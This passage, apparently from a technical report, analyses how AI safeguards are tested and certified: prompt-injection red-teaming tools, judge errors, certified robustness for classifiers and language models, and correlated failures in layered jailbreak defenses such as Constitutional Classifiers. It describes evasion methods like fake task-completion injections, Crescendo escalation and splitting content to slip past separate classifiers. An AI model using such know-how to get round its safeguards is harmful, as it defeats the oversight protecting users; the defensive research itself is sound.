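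*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how much automated red-team tools repeat themselves. The study ran PISmith and RL-Hammer, two tools that use reinforcement learning to write prompt injections, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith broke 69 percent of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33 percent and collected 4,282.

To measure variety, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, leaving out details such as account numbers. They reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic strategies, such as pretending that the user's task is finished and then giving a new one. A second language model graded, from 0 to 1, how completely these strategies explained attacks from a different source. If a tool kept discovering new strategies, this score should have risen throughout the run.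 For RL-Hammer it leveled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and for PISmith it stopped rising, or fell, after an early stage. When He and colleagues built a tool that earned an extra reward for new strategies, the score reached about 0.60.

Both older tools already had a reward or adjustment meant to encourage variety, but it acted on an attack's wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool could satisfy it by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

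The repetition also seems to matter when developers use the attacks for training. He and colleagues trained agents to resist each collection, then attacked them with three methods they had not seen. With reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, the most successful method succeeded on 47.5 percent of the test tasks against the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5 percent against the agent trained on RL-Hammer's. The larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of four settings.

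Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that those percentages amount to 19 and 11 broken tasks out of 40, and that simple attacks had already broken all 40 on an unprotected model. The exact confidence intervals, about 32 to 64 percent and 15 to 44 percent, overlap. In the other three settings, the two agents differed by only one or two tasks. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that a larger collection makes an agent weaker. It provides better evidence that thousands of additional attacks brought no clear benefit, as one would expect if most of them were copies.

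A tester can report the number of distinct strategies next to the number of attacks. The strategy count depends on how finely someone divides strategies, and in this study a language model made most of the divisions. Even from a rough count, a reader could tell whether "10,000 attacks" is closer to 20 independent attempts or to 2,000.

### Errors by the judge

The exact interval covers only sampling error, not mistakes in judging which attempts succeeded, which can be much larger. Nguyen and colleagues tested persuasion-based jailbreaks on three small models, for 150 combinations of request and model. One judge counted 79 successes, or 52.7 percent, with an exact interval of about 44 to 61 percent. Another judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, counted 10, or 6.7 percent. For some other jailbreaks, the classifier counted far more successes than the first judge, so neither judge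 was consistently stricter.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with people. The researchers attacked four open models with five methods and collected 6,642 responses that one automated judge had classified as harmful, then had people rate each one. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other widely used judges agreed with the human ratings only slightly more often than chance would. Earlier studies had found high agreement, but mostly on ordinary responses, whereas attacks often produce garbled or evasive text.

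The comparison tests the judges on harder cases than they would usually see. One judge had already counted every response in the sample as a success, rightly or wrongly, so the sample leaves out the plain refusals that make up most of a typical test and that any judge can recognize. But the doubtful responses largely determine a measured success rate, because they are the ones a judge might count as successes. The study found that false alarms especially inflate the measured success rate of Best-of-N, the attack that makes random changes to a request, because it produces up to 10,000 responses per request.

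A tester who knows the judge's rates of recognized successes (TPR) and false alarms (FPR) can turn the earlier formula around. If the measured rate is *m*, the true rate is

(*m* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The formula correctly gives 50 percent for both imaginary systems, whose measured rates were 60 and 46 percent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction that multiplies the measured rate by the share of flagged responses that people confirm as harmful. If people confirm half of them, a measured 40 percent becomes 20 percent. This corrects for false alarms but not for successful attacks that the judge missed.

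Correcting the measured success rate for the judge's errors works poorly when a defense is strong. If a judge flags 1.5 percent of responses and its false alarm rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 percent, the attack's true success rate could be anything from zero to about 1 percent. Running more attempts would not narrow that range. The tester has to measure the judge's errors more precisely or have people read the flagged responses, which is practical for a strong defense because few responses are flagged.

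Missed successes are harder to deal with, because a clean result gives people nothing to check. If the judge recognizes only a share TPR of real successes, each attempt produces a recognized success with probability TPR × *p*. A clean test then bounds that product at 3/*n*, so the bound on the true rate is

*p* = 3 / (*n* × TPR).

If a judge recognizes only half of the real successes, the bound doubles. It therefore helps to define success as something a program can check, such as whether a secret string appears in an outgoing email. The browser test used such a program, but jailbreak tests usually cannot, because deciding whether an answer gives real help with a harmful task requires judgment.

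### What a tight claim costs

By the rule of three, ruling out an attack success rate of one in 100 or higher with 95% confidence takes about 300 attempts with no successful attack. Lowering that bound tenfold takes ten times as many attempts, so ruling out one in 10,000 takes about 30,000, and ruling out one in a million takes about 3 million.

The mass mailer sends one email to each of 100,000 users. An owner who wants fewer than one victim on average needs the attack's success rate to be below one in 100,000. Demonstrating that would take about 300,000 independent attempts, all of which fail. At the price of the mail-assistant challenge, $500 in model usage for 6,000 emails, the attempts would cost about $25,000. Many companies could afford that, but it would be much harder to find 300,000 attacks that are not mostly copies of one another.

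Kaur calculates how much a clean result, meaning one with no harmful answers, should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses, that a model gives harmful answers at a certain rate and that it does so at half that rate. Suppose none of 520 prompts, the size of a common collection called AdvBench, produces a harmful answer. If the two rates are 1 and 0.5 percent, this result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which makes it strong evidence for that rate. If they are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, it is only 1.3 times as likely. If they are 0.001 and 0.0005 percent, the result is almost equally likely under both, so it provides almost no evidence for either.

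In this comparison, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer if the higher rate is above about 0.13 percent, and weaker below that. If the higher rate is less than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not double the odds in favor of the lower rate. Kaur does not claim that any particular kind of harm is that rare, since nobody has reliable figures. But help with biological weapons could be, and a developer would then need evidence other than a larger set of prompts.

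Better attacks can reduce the number of tests needed. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that would succeed 90 percent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 percent of the time against a safe one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of nine. With ordinary prompts that succeed 0.1 percent of the time against an unsafe model and 0.05 percent of the time against a safe one, it would take about 4,400 failed attempts in a row to raise the odds as much. A campaign that succeeds 90 percent of the time against both kinds of model doesn't help tell them apart. These percentages are illustrations, and a tester rarely knows how often a campaign would succeed against a model that is definitely safe.

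Engineers of safety-critical software met the same limit long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli (1993) and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that testing alone cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. Suppose a flight-control program must fail at most once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine and 340 years on a thousand. If the program changed during that time, the earlier hours might no longer count. Developers of language models have this problem too, because they replace their models every few months.

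Establishing a small difference in failure rates takes many trials, even when failures are common. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers a test meant to certify that a system's failure rate has not risen above a reference level. In one example from simulated robots, the reference rate is 45 percent. The test should pass a system with a 45 percent failure rate at least 95 percent of the time, and one with a 46 percent failure rate at most 0.625 percent of the time. Singh calculates that any such test needs at least about 22,942 trials on average when the true rate is 45 percent, while the experiment had room for only 40.

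The minimum number of trials grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin roughly quadruples the minimum. With a margin of ten percentage points instead of one, the same formula gives about 230 trials. Testing whether an update has made an agent slightly worse may therefore take far more trials than testing whether it has made the agent much worse.

These calculations apply to the system and the attackers as they were during the test. Singh also proves that a test cannot bound the harm from an attacker who starts after it ends, which is one reason to keep monitoring a system after release.

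## Guarantees proved against a defined set of attacks

A red-team test covers only the attacks that somebody tried. A robustness certificate is a proof that no attack in a defined set changes the outcome, even one nobody has thought of yet. The bounds check on a 64-byte name has a simple proof of this kind, since anyone who reads the line can see that it rejects any name longer than 64 bytes. Nobody can verify a neural network by reading it, because its behavior depends on millions or billions of learned numbers.

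Researchers first developed certificates for image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. For a small network, a program can trace how every change up to a certain size would spread through the layers and check that none alters the label. These methods did not scale to the large networks that recognize ordinary photographs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that works for a network of any size because it needs only the network's outputs.

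### Randomized smoothing step by step

An image is a list of pixel values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in these values. A change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

To certify an image, the defender proceeds as follows.

1. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and ask the classifier for a label. Repeat this 100 times and note the most common label, say "stop sign".
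2. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many receive that label. The first 100 copies do not count, because they determined the choice of label and would favor it.
3. From this count, calculate a binomial lower bound *p* on the true share of noisy copies labeled "stop sign", with 99.9% confidence.
4. If *p* is above one half, certify the label for all changes smaller than the radius *R* = σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*). Otherwise, abstain.

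Φ<sup>−1</sup>, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.5) is 0 and Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.977) is about 2. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which gives the majority label over all possible noise, not to the original network.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose an attacker changes the image by an amount of size *D*. The noisy copies of the original form a cloud around it, and the copies of the changed image form an identical cloud a distance *D* away. If *D* is small compared with σ, the two clouds mostly overlap. The defender knows only that the network answers "stop sign" on at least a share *p* of the first cloud. The proof assumes the worst about the rest, which is that all the wrong answers lie beyond a flat boundary, in exactly the direction of the attack. This boundary is Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) standard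 deviations from the center of the first cloud. The attack moves the center *D*/σ standard deviations closer to it, so the share of "stop sign" answers in the second cloud is at least

Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) − *D*/σ).

This is above one half if *D* is less than σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*). Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about the network.

Suppose all 100,000 copies receive the same label. If the true share were *p*, this would happen with probability *p*<sup>100,000</sup>. Setting that probability to 0.001 gives *p* = 0.99993 and a radius of about 3.8σ. If 1,000 of the copies had received another label, the radius would be about 2.3σ. A million copies with the same label would extend it only to about 4.3σ, so further sampling soon adds little. More noise also extends the radius, but it makes the picture harder to recognize.

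Cohen and colleagues measured how accuracy falls as the radius grows on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For a radius of 0.5, their best classifier labeled 67 percent of unattacked images correctly and could certify the correct label for 49 percent. For a radius of 3, these figures fell to 44 and 12 percent. Certifying one image took 110 seconds on a graphics card.

### Proof, confidence and random inputs

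The methods that trace every change through a small network prove that every attack inside the set fails. Randomized smoothing proves this with 99.9% confidence, because the defender estimates *p* from samples. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that misleadingly favorable samples made the radius too large, not the share of attacks that succeed. Every attack within a correct radius fails against the smoothed classifier, but if the radius is too large, some attack within it may work every time. The confidence applies to each image separately, so among 1,000 certified images, up to one radius may be wrong on average.

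In practice, the software takes a vote over a limited number of noisy copies, which adds another small chance of error to each answer. An attacker inside the radius can also make the software abstain by pushing the vote close to a tie. The owner of a filter that must always decide needs to choose what happens when the software abstains.

A much weaker claim is that a random input rarely causes a failure. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates the probability that an input from a stated distribution makes a network violate a requirement, such as steering an unmanned aircraft away from a collision. Since failures may be too rare to find by plain sampling, the program samples inputs and keeps those that came closest to failing, for example the closest tenth. It then generates variations of them and again keeps the closest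 tenth. If it takes six rounds to reach failures, the probability of failure is about one in a million. If the program reaches a preset probability limit without finding a failure, Webb and colleagues conclude that the probability is very likely below that limit, though failures may still exist.

Such an estimate is useful for accidents, but attackers don't choose inputs at random. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the boundary between two labels is flat and is at a distance of 1. An attacker who knows the right direction needs a change only slightly larger than 1. A change of size 100 in a random direction would cross the boundary only about one time in 20,000, because nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary. Randomized smoothing uses random noise to give guarantees against attackers, but only for changes much smaller than the noise. For the same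 photograph, adding noise with a total size of about 100 can certify that no change smaller than about 1 will alter the label.

Several recent certificates for language models also concern random draws. *BEAVER* (2025) calculates bounds for each prompt without sampling, but its results for a distribution of prompts rest on 300 random draws per task. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt, and *C-SafeGen* (2026) gives a high-confidence upper bound on the risk from a safeguarded model. An attacker can still search for risky prompts and send only those.

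A bound of this kind can also show that a system is weak. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) tested how agents choose among tools when some useless ones have labels such as "v2" or "[official]" added to their names. In one such setting, the paper certifies that the selection met its requirement at most 20 percent of the time. An attacker who chose the names deliberately could presumably do more damage.

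### The first certificates for language models

A defender can't add a little noise to a word as they can to the pixel values of an image. Most certificates for text therefore cover attacks that add or change up to a set number of tokens or characters.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, considered attackers who add tokens to a harmful request. Their method, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a limit of *d* tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the method blocks the prompt. Suppose an attacker appends 20 tokens to a request that the filter would flag on its own. With *d* = 20, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the method blocks the prompt whatever the 20 tokens are. A vocabulary of 32,000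 tokens allows about 10<sup>90</sup> such endings, including any that GCG could find.

The proof guarantees only the rate at which the filter already recognizes harmful requests. A filter based on Llama 2 recognized 92 percent of 520 harmful requests, so its certified detection rate is also 92 percent. A smaller model trained for the task recognized all 120 harmful requests in its test. Each additional check increases the chance of flagging a harmless prompt by mistake, but with up to 20 deletions, the Llama 2 version still let 97 percent of harmless prompts through.

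The method takes much longer when the attacker has more freedom in placing the added tokens. If they can form one block anywhere in the prompt, the method has to try deleting every possible block. With the smaller model, this took 0.3 seconds per prompt for blocks of up to 30 tokens. If the attacker can scatter the tokens, the method has to try every combination of deletions. That took 0.32 seconds for up to two tokens and 28 seconds for up to six, since even a 26-token prompt has more than 300,000 versions with at most six tokens missing.

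*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted smoothing more directly. The defense randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt, gets an answer to each and checks whether most of the answers are harmful. It then returns an answer that agrees with the majority. Strings from GCG usually stop working when a few characters change, and the defense lowered their success rate to below 1 percent on two small models, from 98 percent on one and 51 percent on the other. When the defense used 20 copies and changed 5 percent of the characters, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent, and each prompt required 20 queries instead of one.

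The formal guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once *k* characters of its added string have changed. This assumption about the attacker may not hold for a plainly worded attack, because a model can often interpret a sentence correctly despite typing errors. Against PAIR, a program that generates attacks in ordinary language, the defense only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) allows for a small chance that an attack still works after *k* changes and estimates that chance from experiments. The resulting guarantee fits known attacks better, but it fails if a future attacker finds text that is more resistant to changes.

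### Newer certificates and what they cost

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies harmful-prompt detectors against attackers who replace tokens anywhere in a request. One version hides each token with a probability of 10 percent, runs the detector on many such copies and averages its scores. If the attacker has replaced two tokens, both are hidden in 1 percent of the copies, which are then identical to copies of the original request with the same tokens hidden. The proof assumes that the detector misses the attack in all other copies. So even if the detector flags every copy of the original, the guaranteed average score under attack is only 0.01. For four replaced tokens, it is 0.0001.

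The defender therefore has to flag prompts even at a very low average score. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.000046. With a million samples per prompt and 99% confidence, a detector based on GPT-4o withstood 2.0 replaced tokens on average. In a comparison of several setups at a threshold of 0.1, the average radius, meaning the number of replaced tokens the guarantee covers, fell to zero. Chen and colleagues chose the low threshold by testing harmless prompts but did not separately estimate its false positive rate, so it is uncertain how many harmless prompts it would flag in use.

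A much larger radius would not make sense for these requests. Replacing one word turns "How can I poison my neighbor?" into "How can I thank my neighbor?", and a good detector should then change its answer. By the researchers' annotation, replacing about three tokens would on average remove the harmful meaning from a test request. But a paraphrase can replace every token and keep the meaning, so the number of replaced tokens is a poor measure of how much an attacker has changed a request's meaning.

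In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduce the loss of usefulness by randomly removing tokens only from the part of the prompt an attacker can change and training the model to cope with the gaps. On Llama 3, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2 to 1.2 percent. The model kept 94.1 percent of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3 percent under defenses that alter characters. The 1.2 percent was measured against particular attacks, whereas the proved guarantee covers every attack that changes no more than a certain number of tokens.

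An attacker gets a new chance with every message in a conversation. If each turn is safe with a probability of at least 95 percent, multiplying gives a bound of only 60 percent for ten turns. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, get a better bound by grouping similar conversation states and treating each group separately. Their attacker may change up to five characters per message. For GPT-4o, an older model, they report that a conversation stays safe with a probability of at least 55 percent over five turns and 32 percent over ten, compared with 44 and 20 percent from multiplication.

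Certifying one model took about two and a half hours on a single graphics processor. For a commercial model, the fees were comparable to the cost of that processor time. This is affordable before a release, but a bound of 55 percent still allows attacks to succeed in up to 45 percent of five-turn conversations. The bound is also less certain than the word "certified" suggests, because the theorem requires figures for the worst possible attack and Liu and colleagues estimated some of these by sampling.

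### Attacks outside the certified set

Attackers have no reason to stay inside the set. They can reword a request, translate it, put it in a picture or add 21 tokens when the certificate covers 20. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover Crescendo, an attack that begins with harmless questions and escalates over several turns. In their tests, GPT-4o stayed safe in 78 percent of five-turn Crescendo conversations, well above the certified 55 percent. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) counts paraphrase among the most frequent threats to deployed systems, but its certificate against paraphrase covers only a finite family of edits declared in advance.

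Image certificates have the same problem. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 photograph by 2 steps out of 255 is hard to see, but it moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 3. Cohen and colleagues could certify only 12 percent of images at that radius. Rotating the picture slightly can produce a much larger change by the same measure.

In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". One reason they give is that a certificate covers changes to the input the system received, which an attacker may already have altered. If an attacker has made a stop sign look like a speed limit to the classifier, the software may certify "speed limit" against further small changes. An attacker who can see the certified radius also knows to search outside it,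 so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing it only to trusted users.

Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is still an improvement, but they expect owners who hear the word "guaranteed" to neglect other defenses. This objection applies more to how people present certificates than to using them.

The value of blocking one family of attacks depends on what attackers would do instead. Rewording a request takes far less effort than running GCG, so a persistent attacker loses little when erase-and-check blocks GCG's strings. Attackers who only copy published strings lose more, because a single string can work for many requests and on several models. If the filter recognizes the underlying request, the developer no longer has to block each new string of the covered length, and the red team can focus on paraphrases and other attacks outside the set.

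Some certificates define the set of attacks by how much of the input an attacker controls, so rewording an attack does not take it outside the set. *SMSR* (2026) applies this idea to agents that save notes after each conversation and consult them later, including when they talk to other users. The certificate assumes that an attacker controls at most a certain number of the notes the agent is considering. As an invented example, suppose an agent finds 20 relevant notes, answers many times, each time from three of them chosen at random, and takes the majority answer. One planted note appears in 15 percent of the draws, so it can change at most 15 percent of the votes, however the attacker words it. If the correct answer would otherwise get more than 65 percent of the votes, it still wins.

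Five planted notes would appear in 60 percent of the draws, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The owner therefore needs a reason to believe that an attacker cannot plant that many. The persistent attacker in the mail assistant's case sends 200 emails, which could easily exceed such a limit. Voting also fails when the answer is in only one email, because most draws would leave it out. Other proofs avoid both problems by restricting what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) presents computer-checked theorems of this kind.

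## Combining defenses that each fail sometimes

The mail assistant has two learned defenses, a classifier that scans incoming mail and a model trained to ignore planted instructions. Suppose each misses 1 percent of all attacks. If the model also missed 1 percent of the attacks that got past the classifier, one attack in 10,000 would get past both. It often misses more of them, because an attack that is hard for one defense to recognize tends to be hard for the other.

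### Why failures coincide

Software engineers worked out the mathematics in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking a majority vote. Supporters of this method, called N-version programming, widely assumed that the versions would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that they generally would not, even if the teams never influenced one another.

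For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it. This is the input's difficulty. Two programs picked at random both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)<sup>2</sup>. Averaging this over the inputs that occur in use gives the overall rate of joint failure, E[θ<sup>2</sup>]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

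E[θ<sup>2</sup>] = (E[θ])<sup>2</sup> + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])<sup>2</sup> is the product of the two average failure rates. The variance is zero if all inputs are equally difficult and positive otherwise. When it is positive, multiplying the average rates underestimates how often both programs fail.

The same formula applies to two defenses if θ(*x*) is the chance that attack *x* gets past each of them. In the table, each defense misses 1 percent of attacks on average, and the only thing that changes is how much θ(*x*) varies across attacks.

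| Chance of getting past each defense | Both fail, average attack | Both fail, most difficult attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every attack | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10% for one attack in ten, zero for the rest | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100% for one attack in 100, zero for the rest | 1% | 100% |

In the last row, both defenses fail on the same 1 percent of attacks, so the joint failure rate is 1 percent and the second defense adds no protection. An attacker who finds one of those attacks succeeds every time they use it.

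Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a less extreme example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58 percent of the time, and two fail together 0.37 percent of the time. If the programs failed independently, two would fail together only 0.0034 percent of the time, and adding the second program would prevent more than 99 percent of the failures instead of about a third.

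In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails once in 5,000 runs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion runs. With the spread of difficulty they assumed, it would take 17 programs to do that well. Adding programs can also make a majority vote worse, because on an input that most programs get wrong, a larger group is more likely to have a wrong majority. Filters that block an input whenever any one of them flags it avoid this problem, since an additional filter cannot cancel a flag.

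### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the mid-1980s, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random cases and compared its output with that of a program that had already survived several million tests.

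Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have been expected to fail together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight versions failed at once.

Many of the programmers made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of the faults affected two or more versions, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analyzed all appeared in versions from both universities.

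Using several versions still helped. Littlewood and colleagues report that majority votes among three of the versions were about ten times as reliable on average as single versions. But some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average is a poor guide to any particular combination. The reliability of a combination that rarely fails is also hard to measure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

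The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes how interest in the method has revived because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program. If one model writes all of them, they may share even more mistakes than the students' programs did. The same concern applies to safeguards, because many classifiers are themselves language models, sometimes from the same family as the model they protect, and may have learned the same blind spots.

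### Choosing defenses with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to versions that teams deliberately write in different ways, for example in different programming languages. Each method, A or B, then has its own difficulty function, and the rate of joint failure is

E[θ<sub>A</sub>θ<sub>B</sub>] = E[θ<sub>A</sub>] E[θ<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>).

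The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. If they tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative, and A and B fail together less often than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

Suppose half of all attacks are in English and half are in other languages. Filter A misses 0.2 percent of the English attacks and 1.8 percent of the others, while filter B does the reverse, so each misses 1 percent on average. If their failures are independent within each group, both filters miss the same attack 0.0036 percent of the time, about a third of the 0.01 percent that multiplying the averages gives. Two separately trained filters with A's weaknesses would both miss 0.0164 percent of all attacks and 0.0324 percent of those in other languages. An attacker who stopped writing in English would nearly double the chance of getting past that pair but would gain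 nothing against A and B.

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies this reasoning to intrusion detection systems, which watch computers and networks for signs of an attack. The two systems with the best average scores may not make the best pair, because they may miss the same attacks. The paper therefore recommends measuring each system separately against each type of attack, and choosing each layer to be especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. For an agent, a limit enforced by ordinary code is a good candidate for such a layer, because the wording of an email can't change the limit.

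Different weaknesses may not make up for a poor defense. Littlewood and colleagues point out that if method B is much less reliable than method A, it may fail so often, even on the inputs that suit it best, that combining one version made with each method does worse than combining two made with A. The covariance also depends on the mix of attacks, which the attackers control. Two filters that complement each other well on last year's attacks may both miss a new kind.

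### Classifiers around a language model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a layered defense that Anthropic built against jailbreaks. The defense is based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In one example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model generates examples of both kinds of content, and the developers use them to train two classifiers. One checks the user's prompt. The other scores the protected model's answer as it is written and can stop it partway.

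The main concern was universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that would get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got the prototype to answer all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

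The prototype refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later version, focused on chemical weapons, was more practical. It raised the share of refused requests in Anthropic's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. In automated tests with jailbreaks held back from training, the model refused more than 95 percent of attempts with the classifiers and 14 percent without them. The thousands of hours of human attacks tested the prototype, so they are not evidence of how well the later version resists attack.

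The automated test does measure what the classifiers added. Without them, 86 percent of the attempts got through, and with them, less than 5 percent did. So the classifiers stopped at least 94 percent of the attempts that the model alone would have let through. An owner can multiply the model's failure rate by the classifiers' failure rate on the attempts that get past the model, without assuming independence, as long as the attacks stay the same.

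Connections between layers can fail too. In one case, the output classifier flagged the harmful answers a participant had elicited, but an error in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. As a result, the participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Measuring either classifier's miss rate would not have uncovered the error.

Later testing found that attackers could get past separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer by making each look harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt.

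Layers are also weaker than the product of their failure rates suggests if an attacker can learn separately what each one blocks. A lock with two 100-position dials has 10,000 combinations. If each dial clicks at the right position, a thief needs at most 200 tries, because they can solve one dial and then the other. An attacker who can tell which layer stopped an attempt may likewise be able to defeat the layers one at a time.

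Red teams tested the old and new designs on eight questions about the same kinds of weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
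| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |

The rate fell by half, but the counts were small. If the old design and the single exchange classifier were equally vulnerable, the 15 jailbreaks found on them would split at least this favorably for the exchange classifier about one time in four. The exchange classifier also seemed to take longer to break. Four jailbreaks got all eight questions answered on the old design, after 27 hours of work on average, while the only one to do so on the single exchange classifier took 100 hours. With the two classifiers in sequence, nobody in the bounty program got all eight questions answered in detail similar to an unprotected model's. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

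The final system adds probes, small classifiers that read the numbers the protected model computes while it writes. They need almost no extra computation because the model computes those numbers anyway. On a fixed collection of jailbreaks, a probe combined with a separate classifier did better than either alone, which suggests that they miss partly different attacks. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a jailbreak that got all eight questions answered in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. The system flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic. It used one-fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier, which had used about 50 percent more than the old pair.

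A classifier can reduce the harm even from attacks that get past it, because disguising a request often makes the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two jailbreaks of the kind that had worked on the old design. Its score fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one jailbreak and to 49 percent with the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find other jailbreaks that weaken the model less.

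### The same probes behind different models

Anthropic also uses probes against prompt injection in its agents. Auto mode pairs these probes with an action classifier, and Anthropic writes in the system card for Fable 5.1 that an attack "would have to defeat both independently to succeed". An attack does have to get past both, but that doesn't show that their failures are statistically independent, as they must be for multiplying their failure rates to be valid.

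How much a layer helps can depend heavily on the model it protects. Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut the share of successful attempts by 80 percent on Opus 5 but by only 19 percent on Sonnet 5 (from 19.47 to 15.76 percent).

If an owner had measured the probes on Opus 5, found that they missed a fifth of successful attacks, and multiplied that fraction by Sonnet 5's failure rate, the result would have been 3.9 percent, about a quarter of the measured rate. This is probably because Sonnet 5 resists most of the attacks that the probes would catch, so the attacks that succeed against it are mostly ones the probes also miss. In the computer-use test, the probes made no measurable difference to the few attacks that worked on Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

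Auto mode did much better in the browser test, where it lowered the attack success rate against Fable 5 from 6.04 to 0.09 percent, with only one attack succeeding. But that test only replayed attacks developed on an older model.

### A safeguard that helped the attacker

Adding a filter that only blocks requests cannot let more attacks through, but adding a safeguard that does more than block may. The cyberattack classifier on Fable 5.1, for example, routes suspicious requests to the older Opus 4.8 so that hackers cannot use the stronger model's abilities. The older model can be easier to hijack through prompt injection, and many ordinary coding tasks look enough like hacking to trigger the switch.

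In the coding test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95 percent of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded on 9.77 percent of those requests and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The overall rate is an average of the two, weighted by how many requests each model answered:

0.95 × 9.77% + 0.05 × 0% ≈ 9.3%.

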